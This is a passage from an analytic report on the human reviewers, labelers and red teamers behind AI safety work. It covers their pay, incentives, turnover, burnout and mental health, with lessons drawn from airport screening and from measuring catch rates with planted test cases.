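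Pay also varies with skill among people who work for the same client. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) reports that Zach Robertson, a Stanford doctoral student, earned $100 an hour in 2024 for writing difficult reasoning questions for OpenAI. Robertson concluded that work with graphic material pays little, while abstract work pays well because only experts can do it.

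But skill can't account for all of the difference. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares advertised rates for jobs open to Americans. On December 4, 2026, the best-paying platform in a typical category of work offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. In the category covering law, medicine and finance, rates ran from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. The categories are broad, and this one could include both surgeons and paralegals. Still, a company that copies the first rate it sees could easily pay several times too much or too little.

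Location affects pay partly because of local prices and partly because of how companies buy the work. Mercor's European posting offered the same rates in Switzerland and Albania. A company that hires testers one by one for a project can set a single rate, while a company that buys thousands of hours of routine labeling usually picks a low-wage country and then pays what workers there will accept.

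Workers accept low pay when they have few alternatives. Nerima Wako-Ojiwa, a Kenyan civil rights activist, told CBS News that the workforce was so large and desperate that companies "could pay whatever". Workers who could refuse would demand a large premium for reading descriptions of child abuse. Sama paid a premium of $70 a month for this work. When Sama dropped the project, most of the labelers moved to work that paid less. One had told the company that the job was "a way to provide for our families".

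Secrecy weakens workers' position further, because people who don't know what the client pays can't ask for a larger share of it. The $12.50 rate became public only because a journalist saw the contracts. At the top of the market, secrecy strengthens workers' position. METR, which handles rival companies' confidential information, pays its application security engineer more than its researchers, and the AI Security Institute can only hire people who pass a security check.

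Each firm between the client and the worker also takes a share of the price. Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told WageIndicator that people who work directly with Meta tend to be well paid, while outsourced workers get very little. The comparison isn't exact, because direct employees probably have different jobs. A client separated from the worker by several firms sees only the hourly price and may not know how little of it goes to the person who reads the cases.

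### Does higher pay buy better work?

In two classic experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, higher pay led people to do more tasks but no more accurately. Mason and Watts (2009) paid participants different amounts for the same work, which was putting traffic-camera pictures in order in one experiment and solving word puzzles in the other. Those who got more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better paid than the others and tried no harder.

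In a study by Mason and Watts, participants who had to finish a set quota before being paid did better work for less pay than those who earned a fixed amount for each piece. An employer may therefore gain more by changing what triggers a payment than by raising pay.

Bonuses for quality are one way to do that, though earlier studies disagreed about whether they worked. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), ran randomized experiments on the same website to find out why. Bonuses improved some kinds of work and did nothing for others. Where they did help, their size mattered little as long as it was large enough for workers to notice. These results fit the explanation that bonuses help when extra effort leads to better work. Someone who proofreads a page twice will find more mistakes, but a reviewer who can't read Tamil won't review Tamil text any better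 by trying harder.

Newer research on data labeling is more encouraging. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023) reports an experiment in which 307 people labeled images under different instructions, some with an extra payment. People with clear rules were 14% more accurate than those with vague standards. The extra payment also raised accuracy, and people who had both did best, at 87.5%. But clear rules improved accuracy at a lower cost than the extra payment did.

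The cost difference is larger still for a company that employs its own reviewers. If the 92 reviewers earned $45,000 each, a 10% bonus would cost $414,000 every year. For far less, the company could pay someone to spend several months rewriting the rules and testing them on real cases. *Better pay, clearer guidance* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2025) recommends that kind of testing as a basis for effective human oversight of AI. A bonus also would not fix the lack of training and time that workers reported in the American survey. There, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they had too little training, and more than half of those with time limits often found them too short.

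Bonuses for reviewing flags can also easily reward the wrong thing. Only 1.8% of the chatbot company's flags are real problems, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 98.2% of the time and earn any ordinary accuracy bonus. A bonus for the number of cases closed would reward this too, and a bonus for problems found would encourage false alarms. The company would have to base bonuses on accuracy on cases whose answers it already knows, including plenty of real threats.

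Former Sama workers told CBS News that managers pushed them to finish early, and that finishing a six-month contract in three months could leave them unpaid for the other three. Sama denied rushing them. One worker said the reward for speed was a bottle of soda and two pieces of chicken. At the rates Perrigo reported, a junior labeler who beat every target earned about $1 more per nine-hour shift.

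These studies used short tasks and small payments, so they can't show how a good salary affects a reviewer's attention after a year. Nobody seems to have tested how pay affects red teaming, where a good result means finding a problem that other people have missed.

### Contractors who hand the work to AI

Paying more per task can also backfire when contractors can use AI to do the work. Suppose a company pays $5 for a written answer that takes 20 minutes by hand, which works out to $15 an hour. A contractor who has a model write it and spends five minutes tidying it up earns $60 an hour. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but a remote contractor can still bill an hour for ten minutes of pasting in AI output.

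The best-known estimate of how many crowdworkers use language models is already old. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk used one to summarize medical abstracts. In a later study, Veselovsky and other researchers estimated about 30%, and roughly halved that share by asking people not to use AI and making it difficult to copy and paste.

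Both studies predate today's models, which write far better and are much more widely used, so the share is probably higher now on unsupervised writing tasks. No public measurement from 2025 or 2026 seems to cover red-teaming contractors, who use AI more skillfully than most people and work alone from home.

A company has the most to lose from workers using AI when it hired them for how they differ from AI. If it pays $84 an hour for a tester's imagination and gets prompts written by a chatbot, it could have run an AI attacker itself for much less. It will also wrongly believe that people have tested the model. The same problem affects labels and second opinions on difficult flags, because a human check on AI decisions is worthless if the human has asked a similar AI.

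Banning AI outright would be hard to enforce and would stop testers from using it well. The company could instead supply the AI tools and log how contractors use them. It could also run its own AI attacker on each brief first, and pay contractors only for problems the AI didn't find. For work that a human has to do, such as judging whether a threat sounds serious in a particular dialect, a supervised session is safer than a form that people fill in at home.

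### Does pay keep people?

Armed forces compete with private employers for people who can attack and defend computer networks, and pay large bonuses to keep them. In *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that the U.S. military spent at least $160 million a year on retention bonuses for cyber staff from 2017 to 2021. In those years, most cyber career fields filled at least 80% of their positions.

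That doesn't prove that the bonuses worked, because nobody knows how many people would have stayed without them. The Navy and Air Force also required three more years of service from people who took their most expensive cyber training. The Marine Corps had no such rule, and the Army's was unclear. A company can't order its staff to stay, but it can pay a bonus in installments over two or three years. Airport screeners, whose pay is covered in the next section, do work closer to a reviewer's.

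Whether a raise pays for itself depends on what each departure costs. Suppose the chatbot company's 20 specialists earn $150,000, four leave each year, and each departure costs $100,000 in lost work and recruitment. A 10% raise for all 20 costs $300,000 a year, so it would have to prevent three of the four departures to break even. A $15,000 bonus for the five people who would be hardest to replace costs $75,000 and pays off if it prevents one departure, though some of the five probably meant to stay anyway.

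The calculation is very different for outsourced reviewers. A 20% raise for 92 people earning $1.32 an hour would cost about $50,000 a year. If each new reviewer costs the company six weeks of work at $12.50 an hour, or $3,000, the raise pays for itself by preventing 17 departures a year. Seventeen is a lot for a stable team of 92, but not for one whose members work on contracts of a few months.

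Money can also keep people in a job that is harming them. The explicit-content bonus made up nearly 30% of a junior Sama labeler's pay before commission, so anyone who asked to stop reading such material risked a large pay cut. A company that wants reviewers to say when they need to stop should let them move to other work and keep their full pay for a few months.

### Pay also decides who applies

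Mason and Watts measured how hard people tried after they had agreed to do the work. Higher pay also changes who applies, which may matter more than its effect on effort, especially for skilled jobs.

Suppose 100 people apply for a reviewing job at $15 an hour, and 20 of them would be good at it. At $25, 300 apply and 90 would be good. A company that hires 20 applicants at random gets, on average, four good reviewers at the lower wage and six at the higher one. With a perfect test, it could fill all 20 places with good reviewers at either wage, but at $15 every good applicant would have to accept, while at $25 it could pick the best 20 of 90. Higher pay therefore helps a company much more if it tests applicants well. METR tests applicants with up to three work samples, pays them for the longer ones and ideally adds a trial of one to four weeks.

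Higher pay attracts more applicants only if enough qualified people exist. METR advertised $180,000 to $420,000 for research engineers in 2024 and $257,795 to $450,885 for a senior research post in late 2025. By March 2026, both ends of its main range were about 11% higher than in late 2025. The jobs differ, so not all of the increase since 2024 is a raise. Yet in August 2026, METR had 35 staff and its founder, Beth Barnes, wanted several times as many. She told Business Insider that METR was limited by the supply of people, not by money.

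Self-selection also complicates the evidence on retention. Vendors in poor countries may keep workers for years at very low pay because they have no better options, while an AI company may lose well-paid specialists because rivals keep making them offers. Comparing the two would wrongly suggest that low pay keeps people longer.

The company can use its own hiring to test whether higher pay attracts better reviewers. It could advertise half of its reviewer posts at the usual rate and half at 25% more, in comparable cities, and give every applicant the same 200 flags with known answers. If applicants at the higher rate catch more of the real threats, the company can compare that gain with the extra wages. If the scores are the same, it could spend the money on clearer rules and more time per case.

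## Keeping people: turnover, burnout and harm

Some reviewers will leave each year whatever a company pays, and their replacements will need months to become as good. A team with high turnover is therefore less competent than its headcount suggests. Some people may be leaving because the work is harming them, and an employer has to deal with that harm whether or not they leave.

### What turnover costs in competence

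Turnover is the number of people who leave in a year divided by average headcount. Ramp time is how long a new worker takes to reach full competence. If people leave at a steady rate of *a* per year, the chance that someone hired *t* years ago still works there is e^(−at). Adding up everyone who joined within the ramp time *r* and hasn't left gives:

share of staff still learning = 1 − e^(−ar)

If reviewers at the hypothetical chatbot company take six months to learn the job, then at 60% turnover the company hires about 55 people a year to maintain its team of 92, and 26% of the team, or 24 people, are still learning at any given time. At 15% turnover, it hires about 14 a year, and 7% of the team, or about seven people, are still learning.

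| Turnover per year | Ramp time 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4% | 7% | 14% | 26% |
| 30% | 7% | 14% | 26% | 45% |
| 60% | 14% | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| 120% | 26% | 45% | 70% | 91% |

The share of staff still learning depends only on the product of turnover and ramp time, so halving ramp time helps as much as halving turnover. Modest turnover can therefore hurt a team of experts more than high turnover hurts a team of generalists. The company loses four of its 20 specialists a year, a rate of 20%. If they need two years to become fully competent, a third of the specialists are still learning, a larger share than among the reviewers, whose turnover is 60%.

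Suppose again that novices do half the normal work. The company then needs about 106 reviewers at 60% turnover to do the work of 92 experienced ones, and about 95 at 15%. Each departure loses three months of work, worth $6,500 at the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid its vendor in Nairobi. The 41 extra departures a year cost nearly $270,000, slightly more than it would cost to double the reviewers' take-home pay at Nairobi wages.

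Novices also miss more problems. Suppose that experienced reviewers recognize 90% of the real problems they read and novices 70%. Of the 90 real problems that the software flags each day, the team with 60% turnover would miss about three more than the team with 15%, or over 1,200 a year. The 90% and 70% figures are invented, because no AI company has published how its reviewers' accuracy changes with experience.

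The formula assumes that people are equally likely to leave at any time, but in many jobs new hires are the most likely to quit. If 40% of new reviewers quit in their first weeks and the others stayed at least six months, 60% turnover would leave about 18% of the team still learning instead of the formula's 26%. Fixed contracts raise that share. If every reviewer had a six-month contract that the vendor never renewed, nobody on the team would finish learning the job.

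### How long security analysts stay

AI companies don't publish turnover figures for reviewers or red teamers. The closest group surveyed regularly is the staff of security operations centers. In Crowley's 2025 survey, 31% of respondents chose a tenure of three to five years, the most common answer, and only 4% chose ten years or more. If analysts stay four years on average, about a quarter leave each year, and if new analysts take a year to learn the job, 22% of a team is still learning.

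Content workers may leave sooner. Of the 67 moderators, data labelers and red teamers whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed in 2023, 46% had done the work for less than two years, 31% for two to five years and 22% for longer. A survey of current staff includes few of the people who quit after a month, because they are unlikely to be employed when it takes place.

Most other surveys ask about intentions, and the answers depend heavily on the question. ISC2 found in mid-2025 that 75% of respondents were likely to stay with their employer for the next 12 months and 66% for the next two years. But in a survey of more than 500 practitioners by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search, only 34% planned to stay in their current roles, according to Security Today's *Security Professionals Eye the Exit as Retention Rates Plummet* (2026). Part of the difference may come from people who hope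 for a promotion and so plan to leave their role but not their employer.

A third study, *The Life and Times of Cybersecurity Professionals, Volume VIII* (Marks, 2026), surveyed 380 members of the Information Systems Security Association (ISSA). Over the previous 12 to 18 months, 17% had regularly thought about leaving their job and 30% had done so occasionally. Of these two groups combined, 57% had also considered leaving the profession, which is about 27% of everyone surveyed.

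Muncaster (2026) reported in *Over Two-Thirds of Security Pros Say Cyber Is Getting Harder* that the 47% had thought of leaving because of stress. But in the study itself, 53% of a smaller group, those who had considered leaving the profession, gave stress as the reason. ISSA's survey also drew on its own membership list, and people who join a professional association are probably more committed than average.

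Thinking about leaving is also very different from leaving. If everyone who regularly thought about leaving did so within a year, turnover would be 17%, not 47%. Turnover depends on the job market too, and employers advertised fewer jobs in 2026 than in 2025. ISC2 warned that keeping people may become harder when hiring picks up, so low turnover in one year doesn't prove that a company's staff are content.

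### Why they leave

Workload is the top source of stress in most surveys. Among Marks's respondents, 24% named an overwhelming workload as one of the most stressful parts of the job, 23% named keeping up with the security of new technology such as AI, and 22% named the fear of getting something wrong, such as missing an attack. Only 2% felt no stress. In ISC2's study, 48% felt exhausted from trying to stay current and 47% often felt overwhelmed by their workload.

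Even so, 68% of ISC2's respondents were satisfied with their job, up from 66% in 2024, and 80% felt passionate about the work. More were satisfied with their team (78%) and manager (73%) than with their organization's leadership (63%). About three-quarters of people who preferred to work entirely in the office or entirely at home, and were able to do so, were satisfied, compared with 43% of those who worked full time in the office but wanted to be fully remote.

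Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, asked 444 practitioners for the most effective way they had found to keep staff. Meaningful work came first with 26%, followed by career progression with 24%, training with 16% and money with 14%. Crowley's conclusion that employers who lead with raises are solving the wrong problem goes further than the evidence, because the question allowed only one answer and other surveys rank pay higher. Among Marks's respondents, pay tied with career support as a source of satisfaction, at 35%. In ISC2's survey, 31% named insufficient pay as a cause of dissatisfaction, almost as many as named overwork or a lack of career growth, at 32% each.

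Crowley also found that managers may not notice the problem. Of 69 security leaders, 59% said management paid close attention to hiring and retention, but only 32% of the practitioners agreed. Some of the gap may arise because the two groups didn't necessarily work for the same organizations.

For *Humans Are Dynamic — Our Tools Should Be Too* (Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues, 2017), an anthropologist trained five computer science students, who then took jobs in two university and three corporate security operations centers over four years. The students had expected exciting investigations but found the work boring. The first student burned out within a few weeks. He handled at least 15 incidents a day and spent about ten minutes on each, searching through 70 gigabytes of logs to match one record with another.

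The students saw the same pattern repeatedly. Managers had to justify the center's budget, so they counted closed cases and told analysts to follow fixed procedures. Analysts with little skill got little access to systems, so they couldn't investigate anything unusual. They learned nothing new, and their managers had no reason to trust them with more access. Some analysts passed on every case that needed real work.

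The researchers broke part of this cycle by building a tool that cut the ten-minute task to ten seconds. The manager then told a compliance analyst with little technical knowledge to handle incidents with it too, and the researchers had to redesign it before it was useful to him. In *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout*, an earlier six-month study of one corporate center, Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues concluded that promotions and similar measures treated only the symptoms of burnout.

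A reviewer who reads 380 flags a week, of which seven are real, is in a similar position. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), which reviews research on analysts, lists false alarms as a cause of burnout, along with workload and weak support from managers. But one study it cites, by Kokulu and colleagues, found that practitioners didn't regard false alarms as a main problem and complained more about managers who cared mostly about metrics. A company can address both possible causes by telling reviewers what happened to the cases they escalated, letting them propose changes to the rules, and giving them some work other than reading flags.

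People who stop caring about the work may be likelier to leave than people who are tired. Mehjabin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Exodus*, used AI models to look for symptoms of burnout in 354,861 posts from five Reddit communities and found them in 12,237. They then compared posts that showed only one symptom:

| Only symptom in the post | Share of posts that mention leaving |
|---|---|
| Mental distance (no longer believing in the work) | 40.7% |
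| Exhaustion | 20.8% |
| Emotional impairment, such as constant anger | 11.7% |
| Cognitive impairment, such as trouble concentrating | 7.9% |

Exhausted people wrote about pay and short staffing. People who showed mental distance wrote about disillusionment with technology and a clash of values, and their posts had no clear link to a lack of resources. Hiring more staff might therefore help the first group but do little for the second.

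Three-quarters of the posts came from a community of system administrators, many of whom do security only as part of their job. Mental distance was also hard to identify, and two trained coders agreed on it less often than on exhaustion. The researchers couldn't tell who quit. Still, the pattern suggests that a manager who tracks only hours and overtime will miss some of the people closest to leaving. Asking them directly may not work either. Mehjabin and colleagues cite a survey of 50 practitioners in which 60% said they were unlikely to report stress or burnout to management.

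Other studies of burnout in security are very small. Thimmaraju, Rispens and Ahn, in *Human Performance in Security Operations*, used established questionnaires with 19 people and classified seven as having personal burnout and six as having work-related burnout. But 18 of the 19 were chief information security officers recruited at a conference, and fewer than half of the participants answered a typical question. *A Roadmap to Address Burnout in the Cybersecurity Profession* (2025) describes how the U.S. National Security Agency interviewed ten former cyber operators about why they had left. The agency interviewed no one who had stayed, so it couldn't tell which complaints drive people out.

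It is also uncertain how much burnout damages the work itself. Sundaramurthy and colleagues observed that burned-out analysts made poor judgments, but Thimmaraju and colleagues knew of no public data from security operations centers that could be used to test whether healthier staff perform better.

### Moderators' mental health

Unlike security analysts, who mostly read logs, moderators look at killings, abuse and suicide, and the damage can last after they leave. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 188 moderators in which 93.1% had moderate to severe persistent distress. Those who saw disturbing material more often were more distressed. The paper also cites studies that found insomnia, depression, anxiety and substance abuse. The 93.1% figure is high enough to suggest that troubled moderators were more likely to respond, so it is a poor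 estimate for any particular team. The link between exposure and distress is more useful because it suggests that showing people less of the material would help.

The best-known medical evidence comes from the lawsuit that former Facebook moderators in Nairobi brought against Meta and Sama. Ian Kanyanya, who headed mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, assessed 144 of the 185 moderators in the case and diagnosed all of them with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), generalized anxiety disorder and major depressive disorder. The PTSD symptoms were severe or extremely severe in 81% of cases, or about 117 people, most of whom had left the job at least a year earlier. The Guardian reported the diagnoses in December 2024 under the headline *More than 140 Kenya Facebook moderators diagnosed with severe PTSD*, which slightly overstates the result.

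A doctor's assessment is stronger evidence than an online questionnaire, but the moderators volunteered for it, and their lawyers submitted the results to support a claim for damages. Even if none of the other 41 claimants had PTSD, the rate among claimants would be 78%. However, people who felt well had less reason to sue.

Kanyanya mainly blamed the graphic content, but the moderators had also lost their jobs and gone without pay, and some came from countries at war. Without a comparison group, such as Sama workers who labeled harmless images and also lost their jobs, nobody can say how much of the illness each factor caused. Even if the content caused only a third of the cases, it seriously harmed nearly 50 people at a single workplace.

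In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case covering more than 10,000 current and former American moderators, an average of at most about $5,000 each. It also agreed to provide counseling and to change its reviewing tools, for example by muting videos by default. The settlement gives companies some idea of what to budget for, though it doesn't establish that the work caused the moderators' illnesses.

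### What is known about red teamers

Much less is known about AI red teamers. Pendse and colleagues report that red teamers interviewed by Zhang and colleagues described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts, constant alertness and moral injury (guilt or shame about taking part in something they believe is wrong). Only seven interviewees did any red teaming, mostly alongside other content work, so their symptoms may have come from the other work.

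Pendse and colleagues argue that red teaming carries its own risk because the worker helps to create the harmful material. They cite studies in which American veterans who had killed showed more symptoms of PTSD than others with similar exposure to violence. Typing a cruel message to a chatbot is very different from killing, and the researchers accept that red teamers know they are not talking to a person.

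Their better evidence is a virtual reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Participants gave what looked like electric shocks to a computer-generated woman and showed physical signs of stress, although they knew she wasn't real. The stress was weaker but still present when she communicated only by text. The experiment measured reactions during a single session, so it doesn't show that the distress lasts.

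*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, a Korean study of 20 graduates of regional universities, is the only study here that measured red teamers' mental state before and after the work. It used standard questionnaires on mood, self-esteem, feelings about one's own group and awareness of stigma. Afterward, participants were more stressed and thought worse of their own group, but they also felt more capable and were proud of protecting others like them. They were paid $38 for one session of at most two and a half hours, including the questionnaires, so the study doesn't show whether a person who does this work every week for a year would get used to it or get worse.

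*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with red teamers, including engineers and product managers. More than half had under a year of experience. The paper found that organizations marginalized the more vulnerable red teamers. It also cites earlier research in which companies treated AI ethics work as a chore and often gave it to women and minorities. Those employees may understand some harms best, but may also be the first to burn out.

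These three studies interviewed or tested 44 people in total, including managers and engineers. Not everyone has found the work harmful; the crowdworkers in Anthropic's exercise felt positive about it, though they did it in small doses. Nobody knows how common lasting harm is among red teamers, so a company that employs them should follow their health over time without assuming that they are all fine or all at risk.

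### Measures that protect people

Some protections have experimental support. *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) reports on changes to how images appeared to reviewers in a live operation. Showing images in grayscale improved the reviewers' mood and was easy to introduce, but blurring them completely made the work difficult. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020), crowdworkers uncovered parts of a blurred image with the mouse, which reduced the emotional impact without making them slower or less accurate.

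Both trials measured people's feelings around the time of the work, so they can't show that gray images prevent PTSD. They also tested only images, and a reviewer can't blur a chatbot user's written plan to hurt a child and still judge it. Software could instead show a short neutral summary first, so that the reviewer opens the full conversation only when the summary isn't enough.

Zhang and colleagues list other measures that researchers have explored, such as covering faces, muting sound, slowing videos, resilience training, psychotherapy and playing Tetris straight after seeing disturbing material. The idea behind using Tetris is that a visual task competes with the images while the brain is still storing them.

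For red teamers, Pendse and colleagues propose borrowing from other professions that face part of the same strain. The last column of this table contains suggestions that follow from the comparison:

| Part of the red teamer's job | Profession with a similar strain | What an employer could try |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a malicious person | Actors | A fixed routine for dropping the role after each session |
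| Living with one's part in a possible harm | Therapists | Regular talks with a supervisor about difficult cases |
| Recording disturbing results | Conflict photographers | Time off after a hard project, and proof that the reports led to fixes |
| Reading the same kind of material repeatedly | Content moderators | Limits on hours, and changes of topic |

Actors are the most convincing comparison, since they and red teamers both play characters whose views they may hate. But an actor has colleagues, an audience and a performance that ends, while a remote contractor may invent abuse alone at home. No controlled study seems to have tested these measures on red teamers. Most are cheap enough to adopt anyway, and a company with 40 testers could start with half the team and compare the two halves.

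Pendse and colleagues note that OpenAI's guidance on outside red teaming mentions mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. Consent is particularly important because applicants can't tell from the job title what the work involves. Before accepting, they should see mild examples of the material and be told which topics come up.

The Korean researchers also gave counseling information to the volunteers they had screened out. Employers should be careful about copying the screening, since rejecting applicants on health grounds is illegal in many countries. Letting every tester refuse a topic without giving a reason protects the same people and doesn't require anyone to disclose an illness.

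Support also takes working time. If each of the 92 reviewers spent one paid hour a week with a counselor or in a group session, the company would need about three more reviewers to keep up with the flags. At $12.50 an hour, that time would cost about $60,000 a year, plus the counselors' fees. Preventing nine or ten departures a year would cover the cost of the reviewers' time. Reviewers will tell very little to counselors who report to the vendor's managers, so the contract should guarantee confidentiality and let reviewers see an outside therapist.

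### Airport screening before and after 2001

Airport screening is the best available test of whether keeping people longer makes them better at catching rare threats. Like a reviewer of AI flags, a screener looks at thousands of harmless cases for each dangerous one, under pressure to work quickly. The United States changed the screeners' employer, pay and training at nearly the same time, and auditors examined the system before and after.

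Until 2001, US airlines were responsible for screening passengers and usually hired contractors to do it. *Long-Standing Problems Impair Airport Screeners' Performance* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), found that turnover from May 1998 to April 1999 averaged 126% at the country's 19 largest airports and reached 416% at one of them. At one airport, 993 people trained as screeners over about a year, and only 142 of them still worked there at the end.

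The auditors blamed the turnover on low wages, few benefits and monotonous work. At 14 of the 19 airports, some screeners started at $6 an hour or less, and at five they started at the minimum wage of $5.15. Airport fast-food restaurants often paid more. If screeners took six months to become fully proficient, turnover of 126% would mean that 47% of them were still learning at any time.

Screeners also missed 13% of dangerous objects in Federal Aviation Administration tests in 1978 and 20% in 1987, and the auditors found that detection continued to decline in the 1990s. The five other countries they examined paid screeners better, trained them longer and had lower turnover. In a joint test, screeners from one of these countries found more than twice as many test objects as the Americans did. This fits the idea that experience improves detection, but the foreign screeners also had more training,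 and the effects of experience and training can't be separated in this test.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which took over screening at almost every commercial airport by late 2002. It hired more than 50,000 screeners at base salaries of about $23,600 to $35,400 a year, roughly two to three times what many contractors had paid, and gave them federal benefits.

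Turnover later fell sharply. Federal audits usually put it at around a fifth of the workforce a year, though part-time screeners left much faster than full-time ones. At 20%, the same formula gives about 10% of screeners still learning. But in 2019 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that about one in five new screeners left within six months, after the government had paid to recruit and train them.

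Detection didn't improve as much. In 2004 an earlier inspector general, Clark Kent Ervin, compared federal screeners with those at five airports where contractors still did the screening under federal supervision. He told Congress that the two groups performed "about the same, which is to say, equally poorly". This suggests that making screeners government employees wasn't enough to ensure good detection, but it is little evidence on whether pay matters, because the contractors had to match federal pay.

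In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. In 2017 it reported a failure rate of around 80%. John Roth, then the inspector general, attributed the 2015 failures to equipment and procedures as well as human error. Peter Neffenger, the next head of the Transportation Security Administration, said the agency had put too much emphasis on moving passengers through quickly. Managers of security operations centers similarly emphasized speed when they counted closed cases.

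These figures don't prove that screening got worse after 2001. The testers in 2015 were trying hard to get through, while the tests of the 1970s and 1980s used standard objects that were easier to spot, and seventy attempts is a small sample. No one can know how a workforce with 126% turnover would have done against the 2015 testers, and it might have missed all 70 attempts.

The airport screening case supports paying people enough to stay. Turnover fell from over 100% to around 20% when screeners got higher pay, benefits and federal jobs, and checkpoints had far fewer beginners. But experienced screeners with poor equipment, weak procedures and an incentive to hurry still missed most of the items testers carried.

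Lower turnover can raise a review team's catch rate by at most the fall in the share of novices multiplied by the difference in catch rate between novices and experienced staff. Cutting turnover from 60% to 15% reduces the share of novices by 19 percentage points. If experienced reviewers catch 90% of real problems and novices catch 70%, the team's catch rate rises by almost four points. If bad rules and rushed work limit experienced reviewers to catching 20% and novices to 15%, it rises by less than one point.

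## Checking whether the reviewers catch problems

The last example used invented catch rates. A company has to measure its own team's catch rate, and most of the usual measures can look good even when reviewers miss many problems.

### What the software and the reviewers catch together

At the hypothetical chatbot company, the software flags 90 of the 100 real problems each day. If reviewers recognize 80% of the problems they read, the company catches 90% × 80% = 72% of the total. Better reviewers can raise that to 90% at most.

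A second reviewer helps if either reviewer can escalate a case. When their errors are unrelated, both miss a flagged problem 20% × 20% = 4% of the time, so together they catch 96% of the flagged problems and 86% of all problems.

| Arrangement | Share of all real problems caught |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 72% |
| Two reviewers with unrelated errors, either can escalate | 86% |
| The second catches only half of what the first missed | 81% |
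| Both make exactly the same errors | 72% |
| Two reviewers with unrelated errors, both must agree to escalate | 58% |

Adding a second reviewer for each flag raises the number of reviewers needed from 92 to 183 and nearly doubles the false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly escalates 1% of harmless flags, specialists receive about 98 harmless cases a day instead of 49. At 45 minutes each, the extra cases require ten more specialists. In return, the company catches at most 14 more real problems a day.

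Two readers probably make related errors, because some cases are harder. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which people searched the same pictures twice. In one condition, they missed the same kind of target both times on 12.8% of the pictures, against 6.8% expected by chance. In another condition, double misses were rarer and matched the rate expected by chance. Two people might share fewer errors than one person looking twice, but reviewers who learned the same rules from the same trainer will share some.

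An AI model could be a cheaper second reader. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calculates that a person who catches 80% of hazards and an AI that catches 60% would together miss just 8%, if their errors are nearly unrelated. On the same assumption, adding such an AI would raise the chatbot company's catch rate to 83%. A second model built like the first filter would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the company should choose one built differently.

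Reading some sessions that the software did not flag also helps, if real problems are common enough. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on an American food aid program, varying the share of detectable errors that the AI flagged from 60% to 100%. When staff reviewed only flagged cases, 17 to 21 jurisdictions met their target for payment errors. When staff also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 25 to 27 did, and the result depended less on how many errors the AI flagged.

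### Planted test cases

The most direct way to measure a reviewer's performance is with planted test cases, which are flags that the company already knows the right answers to and mixes into the ordinary work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that many countries require something similar at airports, where software projects images of guns and explosives into X-ray pictures of real bags.

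The number of planted problems needed depends on the miss rate and on how precisely the company wants to know it:

cases = 1.96² × miss rate × (1 − miss rate) ÷ margin²

Estimating a miss rate near 10% to within three percentage points, at 95% confidence, requires about 385 cases (1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.03²). Reviewing them at 4 minutes per case would take about 26 hours in total, which is very little for a team of 92.

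If reviewers catch all 300 planted problems, their true miss rate is probably below 1%, because a team that missed 1% would catch all 300 only 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The same calculation can be dangerously misleading when an auditor rereads 300 flags that reviewers dismissed. If the auditor finds no mistakes, the error rate among dismissed flags is probably below 1%, but 1% of the roughly 4,900 flags dismissed each day is 49, more than half of the 90 real problems that the software flagged. Even if reviewers missed 20% of those 90 problems, a sample of 300 dismissed flags would contain only about one mistake.

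Planted cases measure a team's miss rate much more accurately than an individual reviewer's. Measuring every reviewer's miss rate to within three percentage points would take 385 cases each, a full week's work for the whole team of 92. With a more realistic 40 cases each, reviewers with a true miss rate of 10% would miss four on average, but in a team of 92 such reviewers, about four would miss eight or more by chance.

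Planted cases also test only for problems that someone thought to plant. A company can reduce this weakness by basing cases on real incidents, with names and details changed, and by having its red team write new ones. It also has to replace the cases regularly, because reviewers will warn one another about those they recognize.

### Why people miss rare problems

Reviewers catch a smaller share of real problems when those problems are rare, even if they are no harder to see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 by having people search simulated baggage for targets. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

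In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 healthy ones into the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists over nine months. Cancers stayed at about 1% of cases, and no radiologist reported recognizing a planted cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases, half of them showing cancer, in one sitting and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed the first time.

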